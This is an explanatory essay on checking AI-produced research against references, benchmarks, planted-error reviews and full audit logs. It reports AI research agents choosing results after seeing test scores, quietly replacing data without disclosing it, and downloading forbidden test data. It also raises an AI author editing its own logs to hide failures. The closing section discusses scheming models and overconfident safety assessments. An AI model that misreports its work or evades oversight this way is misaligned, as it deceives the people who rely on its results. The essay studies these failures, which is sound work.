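| Instructions to test A and B on a newly written exam | Discover that B's lead disappears |

The jobs in the last two rows don't require a different model. A second copy of the AI author could do either, provided it reported what it found and didn't explain the result away.

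## Reference implementations, known answers and outside measurements

When two AI-written versions of a study disagree, the reader knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. A reference implementation is a version people trust enough that, when another version disagrees with it, they presume the other version is wrong.

Trusting a reference requires a reason other than its agreement with the version under test. It isn't enough that someone else wrote the reference separately. The documentation for Nalu, a program that simulates fluid flow, does not count comparison with another program as a rigorous test, because the other program has errors too. A reason to trust a reference also supports only some premises. Testing a kitchen scale with a standard weight gives a cook reason to trust its readings in grams, but doesn't show whether the recipe is any good.

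### Answers known in advance

The most reliable known answers come from mathematics. Some equations have exact solutions that people can check by hand, and a program that solves those equations should reproduce them. But exact solutions exist mostly for simple cases, which may leave much of the program untested. Some early claims about the accuracy of commercial fluid-flow software relied on flows so simple that one term of the equations, which describes how a moving fluid carries its own momentum along, was always zero, so a program that got this term wrong would still have passed.

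The method of manufactured solutions makes it possible to test harder cases by working backwards:

1. Choose the answer.
2. Put it into the equation and work out which input would produce it.
3. Run the program on that input.
4. Compare the output with the chosen answer.

Suppose a program predicts the amount *u* of a drug in a patient's blood. A drip supplies the drug at a rate *f*, and the body removes it at a rate of 2*u* per hour, so

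u′ + 2u = f

where u′ is the rate at which *u* changes. The tester chooses u = t², where *t* is the time in hours. Then u′ = 2t, so *f* has to be 2t + 2t². With this drip and no drug in the blood at the start, the program should give 1 after one hour. If a programmer has typed 3 instead of 2, it gives about 0.82.

Roache explains in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that the solutions need not be physically realistic, because the test is purely mathematical, so it doesn't matter that no doctor would set up such a drip. The solutions do need to be complicated enough to expose mistakes. If the tester had chosen a constant u = 5, u′ would always be zero, and a program that tripled u′ by mistake would still pass.

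Most such programs only approximate the answer, so testers also check how quickly the error shrinks as the program takes smaller steps. For example, halving the step might be expected to cut the error to a quarter. PyLith's *Method of Manufactured Solutions* describes this check for software that models the Earth's crust. Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan, in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification*, point out that the method misses coding mistakes whose effects shrink at the same rate as the approximation error. A Sandia National Labs report used blind tests to show which coding mistakes the method can and cannot expose. It concluded that testers can be highly confident the method will find every mistake that stops a program from solving its equations correctly.

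A manufactured solution tests only whether the program solves its equation correctly, so it cannot reveal that the equation is the wrong one. Alcohol, for example, leaves the blood at a nearly constant rate regardless of how much is present. A program that used the drug equation for alcohol would pass every manufactured test and still make wrong predictions. Ruling out faults in the code is still useful. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, cite scientists who thought they needed a different physical model or a new algorithm until they found small faults in their code.

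Certified datasets provide a similar check for statistical software. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes datasets with certified results, such as averages and regression coefficients, that a program should reproduce. Programs can make errors even on simple data. The numbers 1,000,000,001, 1,000,000,002 and 1,000,000,003 have a standard deviation of 1, but a program that uses a common shortcut can return 0, because it subtracts two large sums that the computer has already rounded. A program that matches the certified results computes its formulas accurately, but a formula may still be wrong for the user's data.

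Testing a premise about the world requires a measurement. A blood sample taken after an hour would test the drug equation, the code and the dose on the patient's chart together. As in Duhem's argument about experiments, a mismatch wouldn't show which of them was wrong.

### A mirror polished to the wrong shape

The Perkin-Elmer Corporation finished polishing the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope in 1981. It checked the mirror's shape with a reflective null corrector, which used two small mirrors and a lens to produce a template of light in the intended shape. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the finished mirror matched the template more closely than the contract required. But the lens was 1.3 mm out of place, so the template was wrong, and the mirror's error was ten times the permitted amount. NASA discovered the error in 1990,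 when the telescope was in orbit and could not focus properly.

The investigators could not be certain how the lens came to be in the wrong place, but they reproduced the most likely cause in the laboratory. Technicians had set the distance by reflecting light off the end of a measuring rod. Some of the non-reflecting coating on the rod's cap had broken away, so the light probably reflected off the cap instead of the rod. The lens then had to move further than its adjusting screws allowed, which should have been a warning, but someone added spacers to make room.

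Two other devices revealed the error at the time. An inverse null corrector imitated a perfect mirror, so technicians should have seen no distortion when they used it to test the template. They saw distortion and blamed the inverse null corrector. A second corrector, made only of lenses, showed the same kind of distortion in the finished mirror, and they dismissed that result too. Perkin-Elmer's engineers regarded the main device as "certified" and the other two as "uncertified", but nobody had defined these terms, and the investigators found no record of any certification.

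A device too imprecise to verify a mirror can still detect a large error in it. The engineers believed that only the main device was precise enough to verify the mirror, but even if they had been right, the inverse null corrector was precise enough to detect this error. It was accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength of light, and the error was about three times that.

NASA had a spare mirror for the Hubble Space Telescope, which Eastman Kodak had made and tested by entirely different methods. Nobody used the spare or its test instruments to cross-check the main mirror, though either could have worked. A full test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the assembly. A rough test could have caught an error as large as the one in the main mirror for much less, but the managers weren't worried about large errors and had problems with cost and schedule.

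The investigators settled the disagreement between the optical instruments by measuring the position of the lens directly, once with light and once with a rod. Both measurements showed that the lens was about 1.3 mm out of position, and calculations showed that an error of this size would produce the blurring in Hubble's images.

### Protein structures that fitted the wrong data

Geoffrey Chang's group had no reference against which to check the in-house program that led the group to mirror-image protein structures. Gawrylewski reports that Chang had considered the program's output as trustworthy as a social security number.

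Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, explains why the error went undetected. The group measured how X-rays scatter from protein crystals. Small differences between paired measurements help distinguish a structure from its mirror image, and the program had swapped the two measurements in each pair. Jeffrey deliberately made the same swap in data from two other proteins. The usual quality statistics were almost identical with and without the swap, because the swapped data were still self-consistent.

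A biologist would probably notice that the protein's spirals coil the wrong way if the picture were sharp enough, but Chang's first picture was so coarse that the direction was very hard to see.

Crystallographers set aside part of their data and check how well the finished model predicts it. This check did give Chang's group a warning, because its first model did badly. The group attributed the result to disorder in the crystal and then fitted 16 copies of the model at once, and the misfit fell by seven percentage points. The set-aside data also weren't fully independent. The crystals contained several copies of the same protein, so measurements chosen at random for the test were related to measurements used to build the model. This made the fit look better than it was, much as the leaked questions raised B's score.

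Part of Chang's protein resembles part of HisP, a protein whose structure was already known, but comparing the two wouldn't have exposed the error. For one version of Chang's protein, the wrong structure matched HisP slightly better than the corrected structure did, possibly because the group knew about the resemblance when it built the model. The group's earlier, incorrect structures also influenced how it interpreted later data, acting as an informal reference.

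Other groups' results had disagreed with Chang's for years. The Scientist's *A Tale of Two Transporters* described early puzzlement that the first structures in this protein family did not agree. *An emerging consensus for the structure of EmrE* (Korkhov and Tate, 2009) notes that Chang's two structures of another protein, EmrE, were completely different from one that another group had obtained by electron microscopy. These disagreements alone didn't show who was wrong. Dawson and Locher's 2006 structure was stronger evidence because it had higher resolution. Chang, Roth and colleagues began withdrawing the papers that December with *Retraction* (2006).

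Jeffrey recommends widely used, well-tested programs over home-made ones. Converting the same data with one of those programs and comparing the output would have exposed the swap before the first paper.

### Faulty answer keys

The answer key of an AI benchmark is also a reference, and strong models' answers are now revealing mistakes in these keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, using experts' solutions as the key. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, though several of those 49 answers at first appeared wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions to these problems, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

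Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine 308 apparent errors by AI models on six benchmarks:

| Source of the apparent error | Cases |
|---|---|
| A faulty question or a wrong answer in the key | 194 |
| A grader that rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| The model | 19 |

One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. One question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the table doesn't show how often the keys are wrong overall. But the benchmark was wrong in 94% of these 308 disputes.

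When a model disagrees with an answer key, there is less reason to trust the key over the model as models improve, even if the key stays the same. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and its errors are independent of the model's. If the model gets 40% of questions wrong, the key is wrong in about 7% of the cases where exactly one of the two is wrong. If the model gets only 2% wrong, that share rises to about 72%.

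Having several experts review a benchmark doesn't guarantee a good reference. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that uses automatic tests to judge whether a model has fixed a bug. Three experts reviewed each task before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each one, and 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required unnecessary details. For example, one task's tests required a function called get_annotation, which the task description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

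OpenAI also found a real case of leaked test questions. Every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original fix or the exact description for some of the tasks. The faulty tests provided a clue to the leak, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced it.

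Any mistakes in the leaked exam's answer key could provide similar clues. A method without access to the key should usually not repeat them, so if B does on the 300 leaked questions, it probably had access to the key, unless the mistakes are common ones.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement benchmark. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

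### How to settle a disagreement with a reference

A disagreement between the work under review and a reference is a reason to examine both. It makes sense to check first whether the question has a single right answer, as the physicists in Ansari's study did. If it doesn't, both may be right.

The next step is to compare the size of the disagreement with the accuracy of each method. Perkin-Elmer's engineers asked which device was more precise, but they should have checked whether the cruder devices' errors alone could explain such a large discrepancy.

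If the disagreement is real, the reviewer needs something simpler that both sides accept, such as the position of the lens in Hubble's case. In a physics problem, this might be the first line where the two derivations differ. In a programming task, an engineer can run the rejected fix and see whether it does what the description requires.

It also helps if the people judging the answers don't know which one is the reference. OpenAI took a smaller step by having its engineers form their own view of each SWE-Bench Pro task before they read the AI system's analysis, though they did see the reference solution.

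Reviewers should also examine some of the model's answers that match the key. Suppose a key has 10 mistakes in 100 questions. A model repeats four of them and gets the other 96 questions right, so 94 of its answers match the key. Reviewers check the six mismatches, correct the key and raise the model's score to 100. Its true score is 96, because the four shared mistakes remain in the key. This could have happened in TheoPhysEval, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

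### New questions for the leaked-test study

A reviewer of the leaked-test study commissions 500 new questions after B's training has finished, so B cannot have seen them in training. The original test lacked that assurance. B gets 310 of the new questions right, or 62%. If B could really answer 71% of such questions, we would expect it to get about 355 right. A score of 310 is more than four standard errors lower, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

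Method A also has to be tested on the new questions, because they may be harder. If A also gets 310 right, B has no lead, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 points, which excludes the nine-point lead reported in the paper. If A gets only 265 right, or 53%, B still leads by nine points and the new questions are harder.

The reviewer has to make sure the questions are new. If an AI system writes them, it may reproduce old exam questions from its training text, and B may have learned the same ones. The reviewer can search public archives for close matches and keep the exam offline until both methods have been tested on it.

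The other kinds of reference would test different parts of the study:

| Reference | In the leaked-test study | Exposes the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | An answer sheet that the reviewer has filled in to score exactly 700 | No |
| Certified dataset | Data with a known p-value, to test the statistics program | No |
| Known result | Two older methods, where it is well established which is better | No |
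| Fresh measurement | 500 newly written questions for A and B | Yes |

### References for new results

An AI system that reports something new has no answer key for its main result, but some special cases may have known answers. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about whether a certain system is superconducting (conducts electricity without resistance). In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted that it was. But the question allowed for the case where electrons can't move between sites at all, and in that case the system can't be a superconductor. A reviewer could use this extreme case as a partial reference without knowing the answer in other cases.

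A published formula can also serve as a reference, but only under the conditions it was derived for. In one TheoPhysEval problem, two agents found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas for a four-dimensional problem.

A reviewer can also ask whether the system that produced the new result can reproduce old ones. *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), which tests AI agents on physics research, included a task only after a reference version had reproduced the expected behaviour. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models derive published results with how well they work out what happens under changed conditions. Five models solved 49% to 68% of the problems with published results, and 19% to 74% of the changed problems without outside material. Success with known results is therefore only a rough guide to how a model will do on new ones.

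The model may also remember the known result instead of deriving it. Most agents in TheoPhysEval did about as well without web access as with it, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. To counter this, the experts who wrote the problems often changed the parameters of a calculation from one of their recent papers. They could compute the new answer with their existing code, and remembering the published answer would not help an agent. But if the expert's code is wrong, the new reference answer will be wrong too.

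Collecting new data is the most direct test of a claim about the world. This can be quick when the study is about AI models, since a new exam may take only a few days to write. In the invented study of tutoring, where tutored pupils scored 6 points higher but may have been ahead from the start, it would take new pupils and another school year. Repeating that study exactly would probably produce the same gap, because the better pupils might again be the ones who got tutoring. If the tutored pupils were instead chosen at random, the result would no longer depend on the premise that they had not started ahead.

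## What AI reviewers catch in papers, code and research records

An AI system can review a paper in minutes, whereas collecting new data can take a year. A reviewer can test more premises when it has more material. Most AI reviewers see only the text, some also get the authors' code and data, and a few get a log of everything an AI author did.

Researchers usually measure AI reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers find. They call the share found recall.

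### Errors planted in the text

For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Dang Nguyen and three colleagues planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. They worked in five steps:

1. A program scans a paper for passages to alter, such as equations, proofs and paragraphs that make a claim.
2. A language model rewrites some of these passages so that they are wrong.
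3. A second program rejects edits that change nothing, overlap or break the formatting.
4. Another language model rejects edits that look like typos or aren't really errors.
5. The remaining edits go into the paper.

A reviewer got credit for an error only if it quoted the altered passage and another model agreed that its explanation matched the error.

GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, an open-source reviewing program, had the best result of any single model. It found 71.6% of the errors in the 24 papers that the researchers used to test leading models, compared with 59.8% when it was given a single prompt. Six models running in OpenAIReview found 83.3% between them. GPT-5.5 found 85% of the errors in how authors designed or analysed experiments, but only 47% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign.

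Nguyen and colleagues also checked 40 of the planted errors by hand. They judged that 33 were genuine errors, five were ambiguous, and two were not errors, so even a perfect reviewer might score below 100%.

Paul Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*. GPT-5.5 again found the most, with 71, and a commercial tool called Reviewer3 found the fewest, with 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors.

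The top scores in the two studies are almost identical, but recall depends heavily on how hard the planted errors are. The models quickly reached the top of the scale on Litvak's first set because it was so easy, so he replaced it with a harder one. A recall of 71% is therefore weak evidence of what share of the errors in ordinary papers an AI reviewer would find.

The choice of model and prompt also greatly affects how many errors are found. Zubeldia and colleagues asked three leading models in one sentence to review astrophysics papers with planted errors. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of detailed instructions, Gemini found 37.3%, while GPT-5.5's detection rate hardly changed.

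Some automatic reviewers have done much worse. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) planted flaws in the logic that connects results to conclusions, and the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

### Missing information

Litvak made some of the errors in his test by deleting text, and all seven errors that no system found were omissions of this kind. In one paper, he removed the details of the study plan registered in advance and a statement that the authors had reported every measure, experimental manipulation and exclusion. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors measured many things and reported only the ones that worked, but no system raised this possibility.

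A reviewer can spot an omission only by knowing what the paper should contain. Litvak cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models had to identify the deleted parts of a document. The models did badly even though they had the original for comparison.

A missing check is often the only sign in the text that a shared premise is wrong. Every figure in the leaked-test paper is correct, but the paper reports no search of B's training text for the exam questions. A reviewer who noticed that omission could ask for a search.

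A checklist makes such gaps easier to notice. If one item is whether the authors looked for test questions in the training text, the reviewer only has to look for an answer. This works for premises that have failed often enough in earlier studies for somebody to put them on the list.

Litvak suggests using the share of planted errors that reviewers catch to estimate how common each type of error is in real papers. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, real papers probably contain about ten times as many as the reviewers report. He points out that the method fails for types that no system can catch. Reviewers would report none of these errors, so there would be no count to scale up, and the same would be true of a false premise that every reviewer accepts.

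### False alarms

Neither of these benchmarks counted false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers to find its 71 errors. The other comments, about 44 per paper, may point out real faults in the original papers or may be wrong, and nobody sorted them.

*SciReview*, a benchmark from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, shows how much false alarms can affect a model's score. Experts planted a few plausible but serious errors in each research text. GPT-5.4 found 62% of them on average, more than any other model tested. When a single false alarm disqualified a run, its score fell to 10%, so about five-sixths of its original score came from runs with a false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under the stricter rule.

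The disqualification rule penalizes long reviews heavily. If each comment has a 5% chance of being wrong, a review with five comments has a 23% chance of containing at least one wrong comment. With 19 comments, about the number OpenAIReview writes with GPT-5.5, the chance is 62%. Zubeldia and colleagues checked reviewers' complaints about unaltered papers and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems. A system can therefore have a low false-positive rate per comment and still score very poorly under the rule.

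The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how long they take to check. An editor can reread a paragraph in a minute, but an author may need weeks to rerun an experiment. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, where users liked 407 of its comments and disliked 283. An AI judge classified 39% of the disliked comments as false alarms and another 17% as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so these figures may not represent the rest.

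False alarms are a particular problem in a search for shared premises, because a single study can rest on hundreds of choices that nobody wrote down. A reviewer who questioned all of them would have perfect recall but would not tell the authors which ones to check.

### What the planted errors have in common

A planted error is usually a single edit to an otherwise unchanged paper, so it often contradicts something else in the text. Nguyen and colleagues' procedure makes such conflicts more likely, because the checking model can reject an altered value as a typo if nothing later in the paper uses it. Dycke and Gurevych describe their test as one of internal consistency. *FLAWS* (Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes 713 test cases in which the planted error undermines a key claim of the altered paper, but such an error can still contradict the paragraph next to it.

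OpenAIReview is well suited to finding contradictions because it compares each passage with the neighbouring passages and with a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims so far. If a paper contained a shared-premise error, the false premise would probably enter the summary early, and later passages would be consistent with it.

Contradictions don't explain all the errors that AI reviewers catch. Some of the planted errors involve reversed cause and effect or misleadingly selective reporting, and a model may recognise these from its general knowledge of research methods. That knowledge comes from outside the paper, so it could also expose errors in some shared premises.

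*SciReview* excludes some shared-premise errors by design. According to one of its two published abstracts, experts were not allowed to plant rewritten definitions that leave the text coherent. One such definition, in the leaked-test paper, would be that a question is "new" if it was not in the last month of B's training text. Every sentence that calls the questions new would then be correct, but the conclusion would still be wrong. The benchmark's designers wanted errors that a reviewer could find by working through the text again, without looking anything up. That is a reasonable test of reasoning, but it omits errors that only outside facts can expose. The other abstract describes a different filter, which excludes items that break internal coherence, so it is unclear how many errors of each kind the benchmark contains.

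Real errors avoid some of these problems. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) presents a benchmark of errors that authors acknowledged or that appear in retraction notices. It could include cases like Geoffrey Chang's mirror-image proteins, where the whole paper was internally consistent. But such a collection contains only errors that someone has found, so it leaves out false premises that a whole field still accepts.

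### How to plant a false premise

Abram proposes planting errors in physics papers that leave the algebra consistent but make the physics wrong. A capable AI agent would change one of a paper's assumptions and carry the change through the rest of the text.

Suppose a paper calculates how long a one-metre pendulum takes to swing back and forth if it starts 60° from the vertical. The right answer is 2.15 seconds. The usual textbook formula, 2π√(L/g), is accurate only for small swings and gives 2.01 seconds. The benchmark's designers could plant an error in several ways:

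| Change to the paper | What a reviewer needs to find the error |
|---|---|
| Change 2.15 to 2.51 in one place | A comparison with the other figures |
| Recalculate everything with the small-swing formula, but keep the 60° | Knowledge of when the formula holds |
| Do the same, and delete the 60° | The idea of asking how far the pendulum swings |

The designers must also make sure that the planted premise is really an error. At 20°, the formula is off by only 0.8%, which could be acceptable in many papers.

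Scoring the reviews is harder than planting the errors. Abram lists four possible outcomes. The reviewer may find the planted error, find a real error that nobody planted, object to something correct, or miss the planted error. Only the last two are failures. A computer can reliably tell whether the reviewer found the planted error, but it takes an expert to tell whether any other objection is correct.

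One safeguard would be to test each reviewer on two copies of every paper, one with a false premise and one with a true one. In the pendulum paper, the true copy could use the same formula for a swing of 5°, where it is accurate to within 0.05%. Suppose one reviewer objects to the premise in 40 of 50 false copies and 30 of 50 true ones. Its objection multiplies the odds that the premise is false by only about 1.3. A second reviewer objects in 20 false copies and 2 true ones. It finds half as many errors, but its objection multiplies the odds by 10.

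The reviewer's instructions also matter. Abram points out that telling a model to find the error in a paper reveals that there is one, while a model told to review the paper has to determine whether to object at all, which is harder and more realistic. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Emad Alharbi had two older models review 165 conference submissions. The models found 12.1% of the errors with ordinary instructions and 22.2% when one extra sentence told them to verify what they read.

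Some premises, like the one in the leaked-test study, can't be checked from the paper. A fair benchmark would therefore also give credit for asking a good question, such as whether anyone had searched B's training text.

### Getting a model to state the premises

A reviewer can question a premise more easily once somebody has written it down. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, automated this step for the criticisms that human reviewers make, which have unstated premises of their own. Their program works as follows:

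1. A language model reads a criticism and the paper, then lists the criticism's premises, including unstated ones, and its conclusion.
2. The model translates the list into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the premises imply the conclusion.
3. If they do, the model translates the list back into English and judges whether it still represents the original criticism.
4. If either check fails, the model tries again, up to ten times.

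Claude Sonnet 3.7's reconstructions all passed the logical check, and human readers rated their faithfulness 4.5 out of 5 on average. Judging whether the premises were true was much harder. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours assessing 657 points from reviews of 40 papers. Eight models tried to identify the criticisms and questions that the students considered misinformed, and most had F1 scores between 0.4 and 0.5. On criticisms that gave reasons, GPT-5's score rose from 0.22 when it judged the whole criticism at once to 0.48 when it judged each premise separately. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

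A reviewer could use the same procedure on a paper's own argument. In the leaked-test study, the evidence is that B scored 71% and A scored 62% on these 1,000 questions. The conclusion is that B is better at answering exam questions. The solver would report that the conclusion doesn't follow, so the model would have to add a premise. If the model added that all the questions were new to both methods, a reader would know to check that.

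But the model could also add "if B scores higher on these questions, B is better", which closes the logical gap without revealing the assumption behind it. Ryu and colleagues found that their reconstructions often included trivially true conditional premises, and one of their scoring methods gave such premises no weight. In the leaked-test study, such a premise might look trivial even though it would contain the mistake.

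A reviewer could get around this by asking the model for situations in which every number in the paper is right but the conclusion is wrong, and then checking for them. For example, B might have memorised some answers, or the exam might happen to cover B's best subjects.

A paper presents its premises as facts, and a model may state them without doubting them. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a premise this way in the superconductor question that Ansari and colleagues describe. One question can't show how often models do this. Testing models on pairs of papers with a true and a false version of the same premise would be a good way to find out.

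### Adding sources, code and logs

Some errors, such as misquoted sources, become easy to find when the reviewer has another document to compare with the paper. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer called Skepthical that has to retrieve the cited papers and check claims against them. It found 46.7% of the citation errors planted in astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 26.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine-learning papers, where the best systems without compulsory retrieval found about 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned that literature during training.

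The code and logs may be the most useful extra documents for research by AI systems. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah looked for four faults in two systems that carry out whole studies, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the systems could not have learned the answers in training. The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others.

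**Choosing convenient datasets.** Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 could each choose four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best existing scores, and 18% when it could not.

To look for data leakage, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data. A method that has not seen the test labels should then not score noticeably above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had replaced the data with its own or used only part of it, rather than seeing the test labels, and its papers did not always say so. The known ceiling therefore exposed a fault the researchers had not been looking for.

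They found no deliberate misuse of metrics, but the order in which the instructions listed the metrics could affect which one was chosen. In all 20 runs that listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure.

Researchers tested whether AI research systems pick the best result after seeing the test scores. Each system scored five candidate studies and chose one to develop or report. The researchers then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Choosing by test score makes a method look better than it is.

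Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI reviewer could detect these faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it, and told Gemini 2.5 Flash what to look for. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
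| Results picked afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When the reviewer saw only the paper, it flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of a fault. With the logs and code, it flagged 78% and 30%, and a flag multiplied the odds of a fault by 2.6. Many flags would still be wrong where faults are rare. If one project in 20 had a fault, only about one flag in eight would be right. The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already a small model when the study appeared, and stronger models would probably do better.

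The leakage result needs some caution, because real leaks were too rare to fill the test set. The researchers created leaks by editing the code to include the test data in the training data, then changed the logs to match. A reviewer could find the fault by reading the code. No code in the leaked-test study shows the leak, because B had learned the questions before the recorded work began.

### An auditor with the whole record

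*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that makes its work easier to inspect. The system works in rounds, testing one hypothesis at a time, and saves every request, result and version of the code. A separate AI, the audit agent, can search these files and answer a scientist's questions about them.

To test the auditor, the researchers took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections. With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965. With only the report, it scored 0.268. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so a score of 0.268 means GPT-5.6 Sol missed most of the alterations. It could also answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss but may often have been the sensible answer without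 the record.

How a record is organised also affects what auditors catch. GPT-5.6 Sol did less well on the records of two other AI research systems. In one case, the altered report left out a warning that the system had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

In a second test, eight people had an hour to find errors in a paper about a DiscoveryAgent project. The researchers had planted 36. Four participants had the paper, the code, the saved record and the audit agent, and found an average of only 3.5 planted errors each, about a tenth of the total. The other four had only the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25. The second group was not allowed to use any AI tools, so the study can't separate the benefit of the record from the benefit of having an AI assistant.

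In both tests, the planted errors misreported something in the record or the code. They included altered numbers, inflated effects, deleted limitations and descriptions of checks that nobody had run. The auditor could find many of them by comparing two documents, without knowing whether the research was sound. Queen and colleagues also note that the results do not measure scientific correctness.

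The audit agent also found a real case of access to test data. DiscoveryAgent was building a model to predict how mutations affect proteins, under instructions to avoid the test data. The audit agent noticed that DiscoveryAgent was using stored predictions and traced them to a download of the test data in an earlier round. The researchers restored the state saved before that round, blocked the websites involved and reran the later rounds. Without the record, they might have had to discard the whole project.

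Another audit exposed a false premise in a study of immune cells, where DiscoveryAgent had to group genes into paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, so all genes beginning with CD counted as related. But CD names refer to molecules on the surface of cells, whatever their ancestry. The code implemented this grouping correctly and the results followed from it, so comparing the files would not have revealed a conflict. The record did show how the system had formed the groups, and anyone who knew what a paralog is could see the mistake.

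An auditor can also run new analyses. DiscoveryAgent had reported that a certain class of genes was especially likely to include good drug targets. An audit agent repeated the analysis, adjusting for how thoroughly each gene had been studied. Most of the associations weakened, and only the one with small-molecule drugs held up. The original work had assumed that the pattern was not explained by some genes being better studied than others. No one could have tested that assumption from its files without thinking to make this comparison.

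### What a full record leaves out

A record covers only what happened while the system was keeping it. Whether it would reveal the leak in the leaked-test study depends on how B came to see the 300 questions:

| How B saw the questions | What a complete record of the study shows |
|---|---|
| The AI author's own code added them to B's training text | The line of code that added them |
| An agent downloaded them during the study | The download |
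| They were in a collection of text that somebody else had put together | The name of the collection, which a reviewer could then search |
| B was built on a language model that had already learned them | The name of the model, but usually not what it learned from |

The last case is difficult to detect even with a well-kept record like DiscoveryAgent's. The record showed that the system had downloaded the protein test data. But if the language models that run the system had learned the same data during their original training, the project's logs would not show it.

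Measurements made elsewhere have the same problem. In the earlier example of the sensor that reports in pounds, the log would store each wrong reading exactly as the sensor reported it, so a reviewer would have to test the sensor to find the error.

The record may also be incomplete. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs. An AI author that can edit its own logs could remove evidence of a failed experiment, so a reviewer has more reason to trust a log kept by a separate program.

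Finally, a log records the choices a system made, and perhaps the alternatives it considered, but not any it missed. For example, a perfect record of Gao and Xiao's stock-market study would contain 150 straight-line trends, but not the results that relative changes would have given.

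## When many studies rest on the same assumption

Gao and Xiao's 150 agents all made the same choice within one study, and separate papers can also share a choice. A reader who doubts one paper usually looks for others that agree with it. This works well if the papers' mistakes are unrelated. If the papers all rest on the same assumption, each new one makes the conclusion look better supported without making it much more likely to be right.

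AI developers could run into this problem when they decide whether a new model is safe. One leading plan is to have AI agents do more and more of the research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), with each generation of agents helping to show that the next one is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. All four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Their argument goes roughly like this:

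1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own).
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would mean letting the model loose where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results say about real behaviour.
3. The assessment will probably have to combine many such results.
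4. Each result is uncertain, and the uncertainties are linked because the papers share assumptions, methods and authors.
5. An assessment that treats the results as independent will be overconfident, even if no single paper is wrong.
6. Developers may discover the mistake only after they have released a dangerous model.

The last step makes this case different from most of science. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and the delay did little harm.

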